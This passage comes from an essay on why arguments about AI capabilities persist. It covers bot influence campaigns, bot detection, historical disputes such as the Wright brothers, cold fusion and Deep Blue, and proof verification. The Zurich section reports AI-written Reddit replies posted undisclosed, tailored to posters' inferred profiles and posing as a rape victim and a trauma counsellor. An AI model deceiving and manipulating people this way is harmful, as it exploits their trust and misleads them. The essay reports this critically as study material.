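X's announcement of the bot farm, by contrast, had 3.2 million views. Some of the coverage made the campaign sound much more effective than it was. The headline of Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) says that China had an effect, but the article's first sentence describes roughly 200 accounts that had "tried to influence" Americans.

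The opposition to data centres was real. TNW cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61% of respondents opposed new data centres in their area. *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* quotes a researcher named Sadek, who found that Americans were leading the online conversation. 404 Media's *AI Grifters Are Making Anti Data Center Slop With AI* found that many AI-made images opposing data centres had thousands of likes. These images came from Facebook pages that may exist only to earn money.

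In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta warned that foreign involvement could become an excuse to dismiss genuine opposition, and that politicians were already exaggerating 200 accounts into 200,000. DiResta used to analyse foreign influence campaigns at the Stanford Internet Observatory. In 2022 the observatory helped examine six Chinese and Iranian networks that had posted 705,864 tweets about the American midterm elections. About 84% of the tweets got no likes, but the most successful one had 31,303 engagements, so an occasional post can still spread widely.

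OpenAI and X, which reported the Chinese campaign, also have an interest in the subject, because OpenAI needs data centres and so do the companies of X's owner, Elon Musk. This is a good reason to want independent checks like Linvill's, although both companies admitted or implied in their reports that the campaign was small.

The posts were about where to build data centres and who pays for the electricity, not about what AI can do. Someone can oppose a data centre because they think AI is useless or dangerously capable.

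### Praise for Codex that looked fake

Sam Altman gave an example of the second harm in September 2025, after reading a Reddit thread full of praise for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. "I assume it's all fake/bots," he wrote, although he knew Codex was growing strongly. *Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI* (Lake, 2025) quotes his explanations that real people had picked up the habits of AI-written text, that heavy internet users tend to drift together in their opinions, and that platforms reward extreme posts. Altman added that other companies had astroturfed OpenAI, which made him more suspicious, and that there were probably some bots too.

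Some evidence supports his first explanation. Lake describes how researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed millions of texts and hundreds of thousands of videos and podcast episodes. They found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", became much more common in the 18 months after its release.

Altman sells Codex, so he would like people to believe that the enthusiasm was genuine. But his remark is the most relevant of these cases, because the thread was about what a coding agent can do. He could use OpenAI's usage figures to correct his first impression that the enthusiasm was fake, but other readers couldn't. Any who shared that impression would have ignored programmers describing their own work.

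### The consultation on disposable vapes

Much better measurements of faked opinion come from a British consultation in October 2023 on smoking and youth vaping. Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore studied the consultation using official reports and a freedom of information request. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that the health department had attributed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses (76%) to bots.

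Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that all but two of the flagged responses answered just three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. With the bots included, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but without them, 79.6% supported the restrictions. If the genuine respondents who didn't support the restrictions all opposed them, about 16,500 fake responses would have produced a tie, which is less than a fifth of the number sent.

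The bots didn't succeed. The department removed their responses before publishing the outcome, and the UK Government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* described respondents as "strongly in favour" of a ban, which later became law. The department caught the bots because they were crude. They didn't follow the form's question order, and they often sent many identical responses from a few internet addresses.

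Maani and Gilmore could not verify the department's classification because the department withheld the technical data, and they could not tell who was responsible. Press reports of "AI bots" also went further than the study. The flagged responses contained only multiple-choice answers, which a simple script could have produced.

The University of Bath calls this the first peer-reviewed evidence of large-scale automation in a formal public health consultation, but there were earlier reports of the practice. The Washington Examiner's *FDA hit with bot-generated wave of fake comments on flavored vapor products* described at least 255,000 anti-vaping comments from a single bot in a 2018 American consultation on flavoured vapes.

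### Detecting AI-written campaigns

A bot that writes a different comment each time is harder to catch than one that repeats itself. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, PLOS ONE, 25 November 2026) looked for groups of suspicious messages instead of judging each one alone. The study used GPT to write artificial messages, mixed them into real social media data, and compared several programs for recognising them. Combining the best program's results by time, user and topic clearly revealed the planted campaigns.

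Grouping messages helps because a detector's mistakes tend to average out. If it wrongly flags 5% of human messages, 50 human messages on one topic should produce two or three false alarms. If it flags 20 of the 50, chance is very unlikely to explain it. But this works only if the mistakes are independent. A community that has picked up ChatGPT's vocabulary, as Altman described, could set off many false alarms at once.

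Grimme applied the method to messages from the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity. This finding is less certain than the test on planted campaigns because only the planted messages had known authors. Some of the growth could come from real people who let AI edit their posts or have started to write like it.

Companies that sell fake-account detection often publish more striking figures. Cyabra, one such company, estimated that inauthentic accounts posted up to one in four replies on X about the 2026 race for governor of Georgia during some periods, including the week of a debate. That figure is a peak, not an average, and Cyabra gains customers when people worry about fake accounts. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) notes that Cyabra didn't establish who ran the accounts or why they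 attacked both candidates.

### The University of Zurich's secret experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether synthetic commenters can change people's minds. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The poster can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written replies there without telling anyone.

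The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the AI received only the post. For personalised replies, it also received another model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their posting history. The third kind came from a model trained on past replies that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, a model picked the best through a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it before posting it.

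*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports in its abstract that personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and a third kind 9%. Human replies earned one about 3% of the time. The Decoder gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas.

Random assignment makes the comparison between the three kinds of AI reply reliable, but the comparison with humans wasn't randomized. The human rate of 3% includes every hurried reply on the forum. To address this, the researchers ranked the AI against individual users, and the generic replies did better than about 96% of users with a strong record of persuasion. The researchers left out 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had since been deleted, which could bias the rates in either direction.

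Some of the persuasion may have come from lies. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A delta also records only what someone said soon after reading a reply, on a forum they had joined to hear opposing arguments.

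The experiment provides little evidence about debates over current AI, because the researchers excluded any post that needed knowledge of events after December 2023. That rule would have excluded most questions about what the latest models could do.

No user publicly voiced suspicion that the accounts were AI, although some may have had private doubts. After the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots on the forum. The university formally warned the lead researcher and later told 404 Media that the results would not be published, as reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

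### Mistaking people for bots

Experiments suggest that people already think bots are very common. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked 964 Americans recruited online what share of social media accounts were bots. Participants then labelled 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bot-like, as human or bot. Without learning the right answers, they then answered the original question again.

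| | Before the task | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of accounts that are bots | 31.9% | 37.8% |
| Confidence in recognising bots (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Perceived influence of bots on oneself (1 to 5) | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Perceived influence of bots on other people (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Participants' average guess was higher than Twitter's estimate that 5% of accounts were false or spam, a 2017 scholarly estimate that 9% to 15% were automated, and Musk's claim of 20%. Nobody knows the true figure, partly because people define bots differently. The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice. Participants' confidence barely predicted their accuracy.

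People who suspect too many accounts will mostly suspect real people. If 12% of accounts are bots, and a reader suspects 70% of the bots and 30% of the humans, then out of 100 accounts the reader will suspect about 8 bots and 26 humans. About three in four of the suspected accounts are therefore human.

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots*, found that people's mistakes varied with their politics. Democrats were more likely to mistake real conservatives for bots, while Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for people. The study had 656 participants, the same number as one of the two experiments in the 2023 paper, so it may well have used the same people. If it did, the two papers don't confirm each other.

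Professionals also mistake real people for bots. A draft report on vaping and social media labelled some Twitter accounts as bots, but a critic named Howard told BuzzFeed News that at least four belonged to people she knew or had met (*A Fight Over Vaping “Bots” Is Blazing While E-Cigarette Bans Loom*). Joe Smyser, who defended the report, replied that its analysts were looking for automation, and that a real person whose account automatically reposts certain hashtags could count as a "cyborg". That may be a sensible category for researchers, but a reader who sees the word "bot" will think that no real person holds the opinion.

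### Do synthetic commenters keep facts about AI in dispute?

One explanation for the persistent disagreement about AI is that synthetic commenters keep reopening questions the evidence has answered. For this to be true, there must be many of them where people discuss AI, they must post about what AI can do, and real people must see those posts and change their beliefs as a result.

There is good evidence that synthetic commenters can be numerous. They accounted for three-quarters of the responses to the vapes consultation, and X counted 200,000 suspect accounts in one network. But nobody has published a count of them in discussions of AI capabilities.

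The second premise has almost no support. The Chinese accounts that posted about AI wrote about data centres and electricity bills. OpenAI found that the operators had also asked ChatGPT for insults against Chinese dissidents and criticism of American tariffs and technology policy. All of these topics have little to do with how well a model writes code. Companies with rival coding agents would have a motive to fake praise or complaints, and Altman alleged that some had targeted OpenAI, but he gave no example.

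How often people see synthetic commenters varies greatly. Hardly anyone saw the data centre posts, whereas the Zurich accounts talked directly to people who had asked for replies. The Zurich results are the best evidence that synthetic commenters can change beliefs, although they come from other subjects and a forum unusually suited to persuasion. But to keep a settled fact in dispute, the commenters would have to persuade people of something false or make them think experts are more divided than they are, and the Zurich results don't quite show that.

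If each of the four premises had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 6%. Believers in the argument can reply that nobody has caught the best synthetic commenters. That is a fair reason not to rule the argument out, but undetected bots can't count as evidence for it. The disputes of 2026 can also be explained without bots, since Marcus, Stenberg, Wiblin and Mowshowitz all argued under their own names.

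Suspicion could keep the disagreement going with far fewer fake commenters, because people only have to believe that bots are common and therefore discount what strangers report. The 2023 experiments support the first step. The evidence that people then discount strangers' reports is thinner, mainly Altman's reaction to one thread and mistakes people made about politics and vaping. An experiment could test this second step directly by showing all participants the same programmers' accounts of a coding agent, also showing half the participants a news story about bots, and then asking everyone what the agent can do.

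Suspicion does the least damage when a claim comes with evidence that readers can check, such as a proof or Stenberg's verdicts on the curl flaws. But much of what people know about how reliably agents do ordinary work comes from strangers describing their own jobs, and a reader who suspects those strangers are bots has little other evidence.

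## Earlier disputes over what a machine could do, and how they ended

People argued about what machines could do long before frontier AI. Some of those arguments ended within weeks and others lasted for years. How long they lasted depended a good deal on who could test the claim and whether the two sides agreed on a proper test.

### The experimenters' regress

In 1972 the sociologist Harry Collins began interviewing physicists about gravitational waves, faint ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory of gravity. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland had hung a large aluminium bar in a vacuum, so that a passing wave would make it vibrate, and in 1969 had claimed about seven detections a day. Other physicists doubted him, because so much radiation implied that the universe would soon burn itself up. Six other experiments looked for the waves and found none.

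The six failures didn't settle the matter. According to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a summary of Collins's account, Weber found fault with all six experiments, and his critics found fault with five. Collins saw a circle in this, which he called the experimenters' regress in *Changing Order* (1985). To learn whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, physicists needed a good detector. But to tell whether a detector was good, they had to check that it gave the right result, which depended on whether the waves were there. A test can't settle a question if people trust it only when it gives the answer they think is right.

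Disputes about AI can continue even after a model is tested. Believers can blame a failure on poor elicitation by the testers, and doubters can attribute a pass to answers in the model's training data.

The physicists' dispute did end. Collins (2011), in *Gravity's Ghost*, recalls that by about 1975 no one believed Weber, who died in 2000 without changing his mind. Collins doubted that the experiments alone had forced this outcome. The physicists he interviewed had also judged each other's work by things like personality, university prestige and inside information about past failures. A member of one critic's group told Collins that the critic had written an unusually forceful paper because an ordinary report of finding nothing "would have just sunk without trace".

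The philosopher Allan Franklin thinks the physicists had good scientific reasons for rejecting Weber's results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) sets them out. Weber's critics exchanged data and programs, and they found nothing when they analysed their own data with both Weber's preferred method and their own. They also fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them, which Weber could not do with his. Weber admitted to a programming error that had created false coincidences between his two detectors, and he once reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart.

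The pulses matter most here because everyone knew in advance what a working detector should show. Collins replied that an electric pulse at one end of a bar may not act like a gravitational wave passing through all of it, and that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the comparison. That is true, but each such refusal makes a position harder to believe. Collins also denies calling the critics irrational, so the two scholars disagree less than they first seem to. Physicists finally detected gravitational waves in 2015, and the waves were far too weak for Weber's bars to have registered.

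Before concluding from one scan of curl that a model is poor at finding flaws, AI testers could similarly plant some known flaws in the code and count how many the same set-up finds.

### The Wright brothers, 1903–1908

On 17 December 1903 Orville and Wilbur Wright made four powered flights at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, the longest covering 852 feet. They spent the next two summers practising in a cow pasture near Dayton, Ohio, beside a main road and a tram line. On 5 October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in 38 minutes. Then the brothers stopped flying for two and a half years while they looked for buyers.

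In January 1906, Scientific American's *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances* dismissed reports of the Wright brothers' long flights as untrue. Its main argument, reprinted in Smithsonian magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*, was that American newspapers, "alert as they are", could hardly have missed such a sensation. But the newspapers had not been looking, so their silence was not good evidence.

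Most reporters had not seen the Wright brothers fly. Kelly, the brothers' authorised biographer, writes in *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown* that they invited the Dayton and Cincinnati papers to a trial in 1904. At least a dozen reporters came, but the engine ran badly, the wind was weak, and the machine covered about 60 feet. One or two reporters returned the next day, and after that none came back. Tram passengers who had seen later flights went to the Dayton Daily News to ask why it hadn't reported the flights. "We just didn't believe it," its former city editor told Kelly. Editors ignored the flights because they thought flying was impossible, and readers took the lack of coverage as a sign that nobody had flown.

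Kelly argues that the Wright brothers' flights stayed little known because people didn't believe the reports, and that the brothers' supposed secrecy was an excuse journalists made up afterwards. He is mostly convincing about 1904 and 1905, although Scientific American reported "great secrecy" about a trial in May 1904. From late 1905 the brothers really were secretive. They had no patent yet, they were trying to sell the machine to the French government, and they wouldn't release photographs or fly for anyone.

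Even so, people could find out the truth without seeing a flight. In December 1905 Frank Lahm, an American member of the French Aero Club, cabled relatives in Ohio to ask for an investigation. His brother-in-law, Henry Weaver, went to Dayton and talked to a banker's family and to a farmer, who had seen the Wright brothers "fly around and around the field". Weaver left completely convinced. But nearly everyone in the club except Lahm and an army captain remained sceptical after hearing his report, partly because several Frenchmen hoped to be first. The Paris edition of the New York Herald summed up the position on 10 February 1906, writing, "The Wrights have flown or they have not flown" (Parks, 2011, *Fliers or liars?*).

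Scientific American made much the same inquiry as Weaver, but by post, sending questions to 17 witnesses whom the Wright brothers had named and getting 11 replies. In April, the magazine accepted in *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906) that the brothers had flown, less than three months after mocking the idea.

Most other people waited to see the Wrights fly before believing them. In May 1908 a group of reporters hid in the woods near Kitty Hawk and watched several flights, but a magazine returned one reporter's article, saying it "does not seem to qualify either as fact or fiction". On 8 August Wilbur flew at a racecourse near Le Mans in front of many of France's leading aviators. One of them, René Gasnier, asked, "Who now can doubt that the Wrights have done all they claim?" A week later The Spectator (1908) told British readers that the reports from America had not been exaggerated.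 Orville's flights near Washington convinced the American public in September, nearly five years after the first flight.

### The missile gap, 1957–1961

Secrecy can also help a false belief last. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile, and many Americans came to believe it was building such missiles much faster than the United States was. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, attribute belief in this "missile gap" to Soviet secrecy and deceptive announcements, poor intelligence, biased analysis, and the real success of the tests.

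American intelligence agencies agreed that the Soviet Union could build the missile but disputed how many it had deployed. A briefing note from February 1961, which Stoertz includes in *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, mentions hard evidence of the Soviet capability from test firings and photographs of the test range. In 1959 the agencies' joint estimate had projected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961.

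Better photographs, first from U-2 aircraft and then from Corona satellites, brought the number down. A secret estimate that the CIA dates to 21 September 1961, now public as the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put Soviet strength at only 10 to 25 launchers. It also records a dissent from Air Force intelligence, which thought there were already about 50 launchers and expected about 250 by mid-1963, while the other agencies expected 75 to 125.

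The Air Force had an interest in a high number, because a larger threat would justify the American missiles it ran. The photographs made its figure unlikely but didn't rule it out, because the agencies had good coverage of only a little over half of the likeliest areas. If there were about 50 launchers, in six complexes of eight, and each complex had an even chance of being in the half they could see, the agencies had a 7 in 64 chance, or about 11%, of finding no more than one complex. The majority turned out to be right. Two years later the agencies had found 18 complexes and estimated that 105 to 120 launchers were operational, according to a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian.

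The public had much less evidence. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and the estimate that refuted it was top secret. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, said in a speech that American nuclear forces were stronger than the Soviet Union's. People who believed him were trusting the government, because they couldn't see the photographs.

### Cold fusion and LK-99

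On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed a current through heavy water using a palladium electrode, and reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. The apparatus was cheap, so laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment within days, although Fleischmann and Pons had released few details.

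Some early results seemed to confirm the cold fusion claim. Researchers at Georgia Tech reported neutrons, a sign of fusion, but withdrew the report within days when they realised that heat was affecting their detector. Most groups found nothing. Physicists pointed out that fusion on the claimed scale should have produced enough neutrons to kill anyone standing nearby. At an American Physical Society meeting in early May, a team from Caltech described a long series of failed attempts, and most physicists stopped taking the claim seriously. In November, a US Department of Energy panel found the evidence unpersuasive.

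Supporters replied that the failed experiments had used the wrong palladium, or hadn't loaded it with enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. This is the experimenters' regress again, and a small group of researchers still works on the subject. But many disputed failures can together change a believer's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* gives an example by Earp and Trafimow, in which an admirer of a researcher starts out thinking a result is 50 times as likely to be true as false. Ten attempts to repeat it then fail. Each failure is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio between 0.5 and 0.8, because the attempt may have been a poor one. Multiplying the odds by all ten ratios cuts them from 50 to about 0.54, so the admirer now thinks the result is probably false. As with AI benchmarks, this calculation works only if the failures don't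 share a cause.

The dispute over LK-99 took even less time to settle. In July 2023 a group in Seoul posted papers claiming that this compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen carried electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. No known material does that. The papers included a recipe, and the ingredients were easy to get. Videos of grey flakes partly lifting off a magnet spread widely, and for about two weeks amateurs and professionals posted their attempts to make the material online.

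By the middle of August researchers had explained the main observations. The Seoul samples contained copper sulphide, whose resistance drops sharply at about the temperature where the group had reported a transition. Ordinary magnetism could explain why flakes of the material had partly levitated. A team at the Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart then grew pure crystals of the compound and found that they barely conducted electricity. Supporters couldn't easily blame impurities for this result, because the purer material had performed worse. These explanations probably did more to end the dispute than failed replications alone would have.

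Quick replication can also confirm a surprising claim. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported a material that superconducted at 35 kelvin (−238 °C), a higher temperature than accepted theory allowed. Laboratories around the world repeated the result, and the two won a Nobel Prize the following year, although nobody could explain why the material worked. So scientists didn't reject LK-99 simply because their theories ruled it out.

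### Deep Blue, 1997

In May 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a six-game match in New York to Deep Blue, an IBM computer, by 3½ points to 2½. Everybody could see the moves, so nobody disputed the result, but Kasparov disputed how the machine had achieved it. In the second game it had passed up a chance to win material and played a quiet move that seemed to him too subtle for a computer. He suggested that a person might have helped, and asked for the machine's logs of its calculations.

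IBM did not hand over Deep Blue's logs during the 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, though it later published them on its website. It also turned down a rematch and retired the machine. IBM's claim that Deep Blue had played without human help was true, but the company defended it poorly. Releasing the logs early would have let independent experts check the disputed move while people still cared, though it wouldn't have convinced someone who thought IBM capable of cheating, since IBM could have altered them. A rematch with outsiders watching the operators would have been better still.

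The small number of games also left room for doubt. Deep Blue had lost the first match to Kasparov by 4 points to 2 the year before and won the second by one point, so it was hard to tell which was the stronger player.

Later programs made both questions unimportant. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on an ordinary computer, beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 points to 2. Anyone who still suspected that a grandmaster was secretly choosing the moves could buy a program that would beat them at home without human help. Kasparov went over the old games with modern software for his 2017 book, *Deep Thinking*. He gained respect for Deep Blue's team and concluded that both sides had played worse than he had thought.

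### Google's quantum supremacy claim, 2019

In October 2019 Google announced that it had reached "quantum supremacy", the point at which a quantum computer does a calculation that no ordinary computer could finish in a practical time. Its chip, Sycamore, had 53 working quantum bits. It ran a random sequence of operations and read out a string of zeros and ones, repeating this a million times in about 200 seconds. Google estimated that the best supercomputer at the time, Summit, would need 10,000 years to produce an equivalent set of strings.

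IBM, which also builds quantum computers and had built Summit, objected before Google's paper was officially out. It calculated that an ordinary simulation would take about two and a half days if Summit stored intermediate results on its hard disks. IBM didn't run the simulation. But in late 2021 Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, produced a million samples of at least the same quality in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors. Google's estimate of 10,000 years had been too long by a factor of nearly six million, although much of the improvement came from methods nobody had thought of in 2019.

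Google had published its circuits and data, so rivals could challenge the claim without access to the chip. Few specialists doubted that Sycamore had done what Google described. The dispute was over how well ordinary computers could do the same task, and the answer could change whenever someone wrote a better program. Google had acknowledged this in its paper, but predicted that quantum hardware would improve faster than the programs.

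### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who could examine the claim | What ended the dispute | Time until most specialists agreed | Time until the public accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright brothers | Passers-by until October 1905, then almost nobody | Flights near Le Mans | 4 years 8 months | About a month longer |
| Missile gap | A few officials with security clearance | Satellite photographs | About 4 years, with the Air Force still dissenting | About a month longer |
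| Cold fusion | Any equipped laboratory, but with few details | Failed replications and missing neutrons | About 6 weeks | Not known |
| LK-99 | Any equipped laboratory, with a recipe | Pure crystals and an explanation of the first results | Under 4 weeks | About the same |
| Deep Blue | Anyone could see the moves, but not the logs at first | Stronger programs on ordinary computers | About 9 years on who was stronger | At once for the result |
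| Quantum supremacy | Anyone could study the data, but not use the chip | Faster ordinary simulations | About 2 years for the 10,000-year figure | Not known |

These durations are approximate because people don't stop arguing on a particular day, but the disputes over the two claims that any good laboratory could test ended within weeks. Secrecy prolonged the disputes over the Wrights and Deep Blue, where the claims were true, and also the false belief in a missile gap, so a long dispute is poor evidence about who is right.

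A public demonstration works best when anyone can recognise success. Nobody at Le Mans needed training to see that Wilbur was in the air. In the 1650s Otto von Guericke showed audiences the first vacuum pump. It was too expensive and complicated for others to copy, but the historian Friedrich Steinle found that no one doubted the results. An audience could not have judged Sycamore's output, a string of random-looking bits that even a specialist has to analyse statistically to tell whether the chip worked. Chess falls in between, because spectators can follow the score but can't see whether a person is helping the machine. An AI agent's finished app is easier to judge by eye than its research paper, but neither shows how much help the agent had.

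Replication isn't always necessary or enough to settle a dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steinle rejects general rules about replication because so much depends on cost, accepted theory and the researchers' reputations. The Wright case supports that view. Weaver took a train to question witnesses, Scientific American wrote to them, and both reached the right answer at little expense.

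### Where the comparison with AI fails

Two years was long enough to settle Google's quantum claim, but frontier models change every few months, and hardly anyone would still be using a model after two years of argument about it. Disputes about AI may therefore end more often as the chess dispute did, when a later system that anyone can buy does the same thing and people lose interest in whether the earlier one really could. The later system shows what AI can do now, but it comes too late to help anyone who had to decide what to do about the earlier model.

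"Capability" also covers many abilities, while the Wrights had one main claim to prove. Their flights at Le Mans settled whether a machine could fly, though doubters could still ask about passengers, bad weather or cost. No single demonstration could settle whether AI can do a researcher's job. The missile gap may be a closer comparison, since the agencies agreed that the missile existed but argued about how many there were, using evidence that covered only part of the territory.

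Another difference is that most people today have used a chatbot, while people in 1906 had no aeroplane of their own, even a poor one, to judge by. Because access to the strongest models is restricted, people can easily mistake the chatbot they know for the best available.

### The trouble with famous cases

Doubters were right more often than the famous cases suggest. The US War Department turned the Wrights away in 1905 with replies that Kelly thinks came from a stock of form letters for inventors of flying machines and perpetual-motion machines. If 100 inventors had written in and two had flown, an official who rejected all of them would have been right 98 times, but historians would write about the other two. The department's mistake was to keep rejecting the Wrights after they had offered witnesses, when checking would have taken little effort.

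Histories also rarely include disputes that faded without an answer, so the times in the table are probably shorter than average.

Stories about these disputes also get tidier as they are retold. Several biographies say that Ernest Archdeacon, a leading French sceptic, apologised to the Wrights as soon as he had seen Wilbur fly at Le Mans. Wright Brothers History's *Ernest Archdeacon Didn't Say That* (2026) traced the words to an article of 9 August 1908 by the journalist François Peyrey. A biographer's 1989 book credited them to Archdeacon, and at least two later authors cited it for the quotation. Archdeacon himself told the New York Herald that the French machines were better, because they had wheels and could take off without rails.

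## Institutions that could settle capability questions sooner

Any good laboratory could test LK-99, a claimed room-temperature superconductor, and the dispute over it ended within weeks. Few people can test a frontier model properly, so for most claims someone has to do the testing for everyone else and give them a reason to trust the result. This arrangement works best for mathematical proofs, because anyone with the right training can check a proof without access to the model.

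### Two claims about Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a public online list of them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's researchers soon deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

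The correction took only days, because the solutions were already in print and the man who kept the list could say so. GPT-5 had still shown a smaller but real ability to find relevant papers that an expert had overlooked. Terence Tao considered this the most immediate use of AI in mathematics at the time.

Seven months later OpenAI made a much bigger claim. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that for every positive ε, the number stays below n¹⁺ᵋ once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model refuted this by constructing sets of points with more than n¹⁺ᵋ such pairs for one fixed positive ε.

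This time OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof before it announced the result. Nine of them, including Alon and Bloom, published their own shorter version, about four pages long, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. Erdős's best arrangement, a square grid, comes from a single extended number system. The new idea in the model's proof was to use an infinite sequence of larger ones. In the published version ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is too small an excess to show in a picture, but any fixed positive ε is enough to refute the conjecture.

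OpenAI solicited the mathematicians' paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, so the nine mathematicians were not a random panel. This matters little because the whole argument is published and any number theorist can challenge it. One of the nine, Thomas Bloom, had also publicly corrected OpenAI the previous autumn.

According to a footnote in the paper, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and people then used Codex to improve the exposition. Readers have to trust OpenAI that the model needed only one shot, and the proof doesn't show how many other famous problems the model tried and failed to solve.

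### Proofs that a computer can check

Nine leading mathematicians won't be available to check every result, but a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes most of the need for them. Someone first writes the theorem in Lean, where every symbol has one exact meaning. A person or an AI then writes the proof in steps so small that a short core program can check each one against a fixed set of logical rules. The program accepts or rejects the proof regardless of who wrote it, and anyone can rerun the check.

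In November 2026 several major results came with Lean proofs. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. This statement about the limits of efficient algebraic computation had been open since the late 1970s. The same week, Lean verified OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about paths along the edges of many-sided shapes. Unlike Bloom in 2025, critics had no missing reference to find, because a Lean proof is valid or not regardless of who thought of it first.

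Anthropic announced in 2026 that Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. SiliconANGLE reports that mathematicians had expected the job to take several years. It also reports that a first attempt failed, and that Claude succeeded after getting a tool called Prove2Me, with several dozen agents generating six billion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the tool, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code in the proof, more than five times the size of Lean's main library.

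Instead of reading all 13 million lines, a reader needs to check only that the final theorem and any definitions it uses mean what they should. This takes a minute for Fermat's Last Theorem but longer for VP ≠ VNP, which depends on technical definitions. A computer-checked proof is most likely to mislead when there are such definitions to check. If someone accidentally defines a type of object that can't exist, Lean will accept almost any claim about "all" such objects, because there can be no counterexamples. A writer can also add an assumption and build on it, although Lean will list a proof's assumptions on request. So experts still read the important proofs. When a startup's AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing in November, Aaronson reported that the proof had a Lean certificate and that human experts had understood the argument.

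Computer-checked proofs can also settle some claims about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. One problem with the scan of curl was that nobody knew how many flaws curl contained. A proof that a program has no flaws of a given kind removes that uncertainty for that kind, but not for kinds that nobody thought to specify.

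Publishing the method helps settle capability questions sooner, even without Lean. On 28 July Anthropic published two attacks on encryption that Mythos had devised, one on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. By the next day, the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Green (2026) had published a long commentary, *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*. When Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods in December, the public had to wait for a government agency to confirm the result.

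### Blind contests

Most abilities don't produce a proof that others can check. Biologists faced this problem with protein structure prediction, where every group could report good results on proteins whose shapes were already known. In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started CASP, a contest that has run every two years since. Laboratories that have just worked out a protein's shape, or soon will, give the organisers its amino acid sequence but hold back the shape. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the measured shapes without knowing which team made which.

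The main score is the average of four percentages,

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4,

where P₁ is the share of the protein's building blocks that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, P₂ the share within 2, and so on. A prediction with shares of 70%, 85%, 95% and 98% scores 87. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

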